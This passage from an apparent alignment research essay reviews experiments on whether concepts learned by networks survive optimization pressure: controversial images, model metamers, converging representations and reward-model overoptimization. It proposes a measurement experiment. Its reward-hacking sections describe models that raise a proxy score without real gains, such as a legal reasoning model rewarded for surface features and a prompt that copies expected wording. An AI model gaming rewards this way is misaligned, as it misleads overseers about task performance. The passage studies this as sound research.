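min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) },

where p_A(7) is the probability A gives to the image containing a 7. All four numbers have to be high, so A must report a 7 and no 3 while B reports a 3 and no 7. If A and B assigned exactly the same images to each digit, the search would find nothing.

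The first experiment used nine classifiers trained on a standard collection of handwritten digits. Thirty people looked at 720 of the optimized images, 20 for each pair of classifiers, and 100 ordinary images of digits. For each image, they rated how likely each digit was to be present.

Most of the classifiers had learned only to tell digits apart. When the search produced an image on which two of these disagreed, people usually saw no digit in it, even though one classifier labeled it with high confidence as, for example, a 7 and the other as a 3. One classifier that had also been trained on pictures without digits made the same kind of mistake. The classifier that best predicted people's judgments had learned what each digit tends to look like, and it chose the digit that best accounted for the image. When the search made it disagree with a classifier of the usual kind, the image nearly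 always looked like a real digit, and people chose the same digit as the classifier that had learned what digits look like.

On ordinary digits the ranking was reversed, and the usual kind of classifier predicted people's judgments better. So anyone who chose a classifier by how well it agreed with people on ordinary digits would have picked a kind that does badly on optimized ones.

A second experiment, with 60 people and seven classifiers of small colour photographs, gave similar results. The best classifier overall had been trained both to label images and to model which images are likely, but a different one did best on ordinary photographs. No classifier in either experiment predicted a person's judgments as well as the average of other people's judgments did.

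These searches looked directly for disagreement, so they prove only that it exists somewhere among all possible images. They also had no limit on how far the images could be from ordinary ones. *Human face perception reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) compared six networks with the same architecture but different training. For example, some had learned to name the person in a photograph, while another had learned to recover a face's shape and lighting. The study searched for pairs of faces whose similarity the networks would rank differently, with limits that kept the images face-like. Some image generators in the argument over Grace's faces limit their search in a similar way.

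Half of the 864 participants judged optimized pairs and half judged random ones. On random computer-generated faces seen from the front, no network predicted people's judgments significantly better than any other. On the optimized pairs, four of the networks did significantly better than the other two, even though the images still looked like faces.

Guo and colleagues trained several copies of each network from different random starting points, then searched for faces on which the copies agreed with one another but not with the other networks. The disagreement therefore comes from the networks' training data and tasks, not from chance differences between individual copies.

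When the networks already differed on random faces, optimization mostly widened the gap without reversing it. For faces seen from varied angles, the difference between one pair of networks grew from 0.07 to 0.31 on a transformed correlation scale. Selection seems to have magnified existing errors. Golan and colleagues may have found a reversal because their search could leave the range of ordinary images.

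### Images that match one network's response

These experiments may exaggerate the danger, because an optimizer with an ordinary goal doesn't search for disagreement. The search that Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* didn't aim for disagreement either. In the study of perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. A model metamer is an input that a network represents in the same way as a natural one.

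To make one, the researchers show the network a photograph, such as one of a dog, and record the activity at one of its stages. They then start with noise and adjust it until it produces nearly the same activity at that stage. The later stages depend on that one, so the network also classifies the result as a dog. If the network's concept of a dog ignores the same details that people ignore, people should see a dog too.

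People can usually recognize an image optimized to match a network's early-stage response to an original image, because it is still close to the original, but they usually can't when the match is at a late stage. In each experiment, about 20 people sorted the images into 16 categories. On images that matched the last stages of ten standard vision networks, they did little better than the 6 percent expected from guessing. Results were similar for two networks that recognize spoken words, where the matching audio sounded like noise. Neither training without labels nor training networks to rely less on texture made much difference at the last stages.

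This search is closer to the worry about optimizers than a search for disagreement is. Its only target was one network's response, and it reached that target without producing anything a person would call a dog. The optimizer that paints only one patch of a bike does much the same. The result also depends on the starting point, though. A search that starts from noise and stops at the first match will tend to end on something noisy, while an optimizer that started from a real photograph might stay closer to that photograph.

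Other networks also mostly failed to recognize the late metamers. Across 219 stages of the vision networks, the metamers that other networks recognized were largely the ones that people recognized. Feather and colleagues conclude that many of the failures come from quirks of individual networks. The part of a concept that many networks share seems to match the human concept better, even on optimized inputs, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to rely on shared concepts. But each search targeted only one network. Different networks sometimes make the same mistake, so a search that targeted all of them at once might still find an image that fools them all.

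Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered slightly to cause errors, made the metamers easier to recognize, but training with random alterations of the same size did not. Metamers generated from late layers still never became as recognizable as natural images. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that best resisted adversarial alterations did not have significantly more recognizable metamers.

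People might have private quirks too. Nobody can check this by making metamers for a human brain, because that would require reading its activity in far more detail than anyone can. Feather and colleagues answer that changes to training and architecture reduce the quirks in models, so a recognition system doesn't have to have so many, but this doesn't show that people have few. If people have many, an optimizer that aimed for one person's approval could produce something nobody else would approve of.

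### Unusual inputs and optimized ones

The most hopeful evidence concerns inputs that are unusual but not optimized. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, as networks improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, even when they are trained differently. In an online discussion of Wentworth's research, one participant cited an experiment in which networks still converged on data unlike their training data, and took this as a sign that the similarity was more than superficial. Another participant objected that the write-up amounted to a table of correlations and did not explain where the data came from or how the author had analysed them. Without those details, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

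In a far larger study, *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the internal representations of 59 models, most of them trained on molecules, materials or proteins. One of their measures is whether the same structures are close neighbours in two models' representations. Another is how much of one model's information the other also contains.

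On materials like those in the training data, the results fit the idea of natural latents. The better a model predicted a material's energy, the more closely its representation matched the best model's. The weaker models' representations didn't resemble one another much, as if the models had gone wrong in different ways.

The researchers then tested large molecules far outside most of the materials models' training data. The models were more similar than before by the information measure, since nearly all of them contained almost the same information, but less similar by the neighbour measure. They performed poorly because the information they shared left out much of what matters about complex molecules.

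Networks can easily agree on a representation that contains very little information, and most easily on one that is the same for every input. Agreement on unfamiliar inputs is therefore reassuring only if the shared representation is also accurate, which correlations between networks can't establish. The result also fits Steven Byrnes's point that shared biases can produce shared concepts, since the models clustered by architecture on the unfamiliar molecules but by training data on familiar materials.

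Nobody had chosen those molecules to exploit a model's errors. Feather and colleagues compared unusual and optimized inputs in the same 26 vision networks. Some networks coped much better than others with distorted photographs, line drawings and silhouettes, but their metamers were no easier to recognize. The correlations between the two were −0.16 and −0.17 on two standard tests, and neither was significant. Doing well on unusual images was therefore almost no evidence of doing well on optimized ones. This would make sense if each network's errors occupy a tiny share of the possible images, because a silhouette would then rarely hit an error by chance, but a search guided by the network's own responses could still find one directly.

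### Optimizing a learned reward

Language models are often optimized for the concept "good answer". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to compare pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy models on those comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and most of them learned from 90,000 comparisons.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the language model's outputs before and after optimization. The gold score followed simple curves:

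best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The α term sets the early gain and the β term sets the later decline. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000.

In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. So if the gold score peaks at the best of 32 samples, the gains disappear at the best of about 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they disappear when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

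The paper argues for extremal Goodhart on the grounds that independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy could not make the gold score fall. The β term also shrank as the proxies got bigger, which the paper interprets as larger models being more robust. But it acknowledges that noise with a different distribution might also make the gold score fall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's thick-tailed errors cause such a fall even when they are independent of the goal. The rise and fall therefore doesn't by itself prove that the proxy's relation to the goal changes on unfamiliar inputs.

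Developers can also retrain the proxy on fresh verdicts during optimization. If they do this k times, the same formula predicts an extra gain of β·d·log k, assuming that α and β stay the same, so each doubling of k adds the same amount. Retraining is a way of relearning the concept in the new states, so it needs someone whose verdicts are still reliable there.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the rise and fall of the true reward as inevitable for a broad class of methods that optimize a model's answers without retraining it. However, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then improve, depending on the conditions. For example, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount is inaccurate but still ranks the answers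 perfectly, so choosing the top one does no harm.

Some proxies are poor guides to the goal throughout training, so their failure is not evidence that good concepts fail at extremes. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), reinforcement learning trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, and the correlation between the two was also close to zero. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a similar case involving prompts. A rewritten prompt raised a measure of how well a system's explanations matched the expected ones from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by copying their wording, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

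How much optimization can a proxy support? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate this to the amount of data behind the proxy. In their model, the gold scores of possible answers are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A proxy learns from M comparisons, a fraction p of all answers suits any given prompt, and the optimizer may move at most K nats of KL divergence from where it started. They prove that the average gain in the gold score is at most

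σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

Once K is larger than the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this limit. If p = 1, the logarithm is about 7.1 with 600 comparisons and about 13.3 with 300,000. Five hundred times as much data raises the limit on the gain by only 37 percent, and doubling the limit from its value at 600 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and searched up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score that a proxy reached grew roughly as the square root of log M, as the theory predicts. (For the smallest proxies, plain log M fitted about as well.)

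Their proof also suggests that a decline in gold score requires a proxy that gives some answers higher scores than its data justify. The proof uses an ideal proxy, which gives each answer its expected gold score based on the comparisons. Under that proxy, the expected gold score always equals the expected proxy score, so optimizing harder can never lower it. Too little information only makes the gains level off.

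### Measuring the naturality errors

None of these experiments measured mediation or redundancy. They compared observers who each saw the whole input, and did not test what each part reveals. They come closer to testing whether Alice and Bob can translate each other's concepts, but nobody first checked that "dog" or "good answer" was a natural latent on ordinary inputs. A defender of natural latents can therefore reply that the concepts that failed were never natural. That may be true, but the same reply could be made after any failure, so we need a way to establish naturalness before optimization starts.

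Wentworth would probably also object to the choice of systems. Asked in 2025 about applications to AI safety, he said that anyone trying to apply this work directly to large language models is probably very confused about natural abstractions, language and intelligence. He wants to work out the core theory of agency before putting it into practice. In another discussion, a critic of such theoretical research argued that long chains of abstract reasoning tend to go wrong without regular experiments to check them. Both concerns seem reasonable, and an experiment could address both by using a simpler system where the experimenter knows the latent's true value.

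The experiment would track both naturality errors as selection increases. We can calculate these errors in a simple case. The latent is whether a bike is red, which is true half the time. The observables are two patches of a photograph, and each patch independently shows the wrong answer 1 percent of the time.

| What the optimizer does | Largest increase in any state's probability | Redundancy error, patch 1 | Redundancy error, patch 2 | Mediation error |
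|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |
| Keeps photographs in which patch 1 looks red | 2 | 0.08 bits | 0.02 bits | 0 |
| Paints patch 1 red in every photograph | 100 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0 |
| Keeps photographs in which the patches disagree | 50.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Selecting photographs for a red patch does no damage, since most of the selected bikes really are red. Painting the patch makes it useless as evidence, but the other patch is still as informative as before. Selecting for disagreement, as in the experiments with controversial images, makes both conditions fail completely. A single number for "agreement" would hide these differences. The last row also shows why a search for disagreement poorly predicts what an optimizer with another goal would do.

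A more realistic version could use the face generator from the experiment by Guo and colleagues, which builds each face from known values for shape, texture, pose and lighting. The latent could be one of the shape values, rounded to a few levels, and the observables could be the left and right halves of the image. The experimenter would first check that both errors are small on random faces. A network would then score only the left half, and the experimenter would keep the best of 10 faces, then the best of 100, and so on, measuring both errors at each step. A second series would select just as strictly on something irrelevant, such as the brightness of one corner, to show how much the errors grow just because the selected faces are unusual.

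One can estimate the redundancy error by training a predictor to guess the latent from one half of the face. Its average surprisal on new faces gives an upper limit on the error, apart from sampling noise. It would help to test the original predictor on the selected faces alongside one retrained on them. If only the original does badly, the half still contains the information, but people have to learn a new way to read it. If both do badly, the information is probably gone. Mediation is harder to estimate because it requires subtracting one such measurement from another, and an error in either can push the result up or down. Describing each half by a few coarse features would let one count cases directly.

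The main drawback is the number of samples required. Collecting 10,000 faces that are each the best of 10,000 takes 100 million draws. But selecting from so many faces also reveals failures that ordinary testing would miss. Suppose the network badly overrates one face in a million. A test on 10,000 random faces would have about a 1 percent chance of including one of them. The 10,000 selected faces would include about a hundred.
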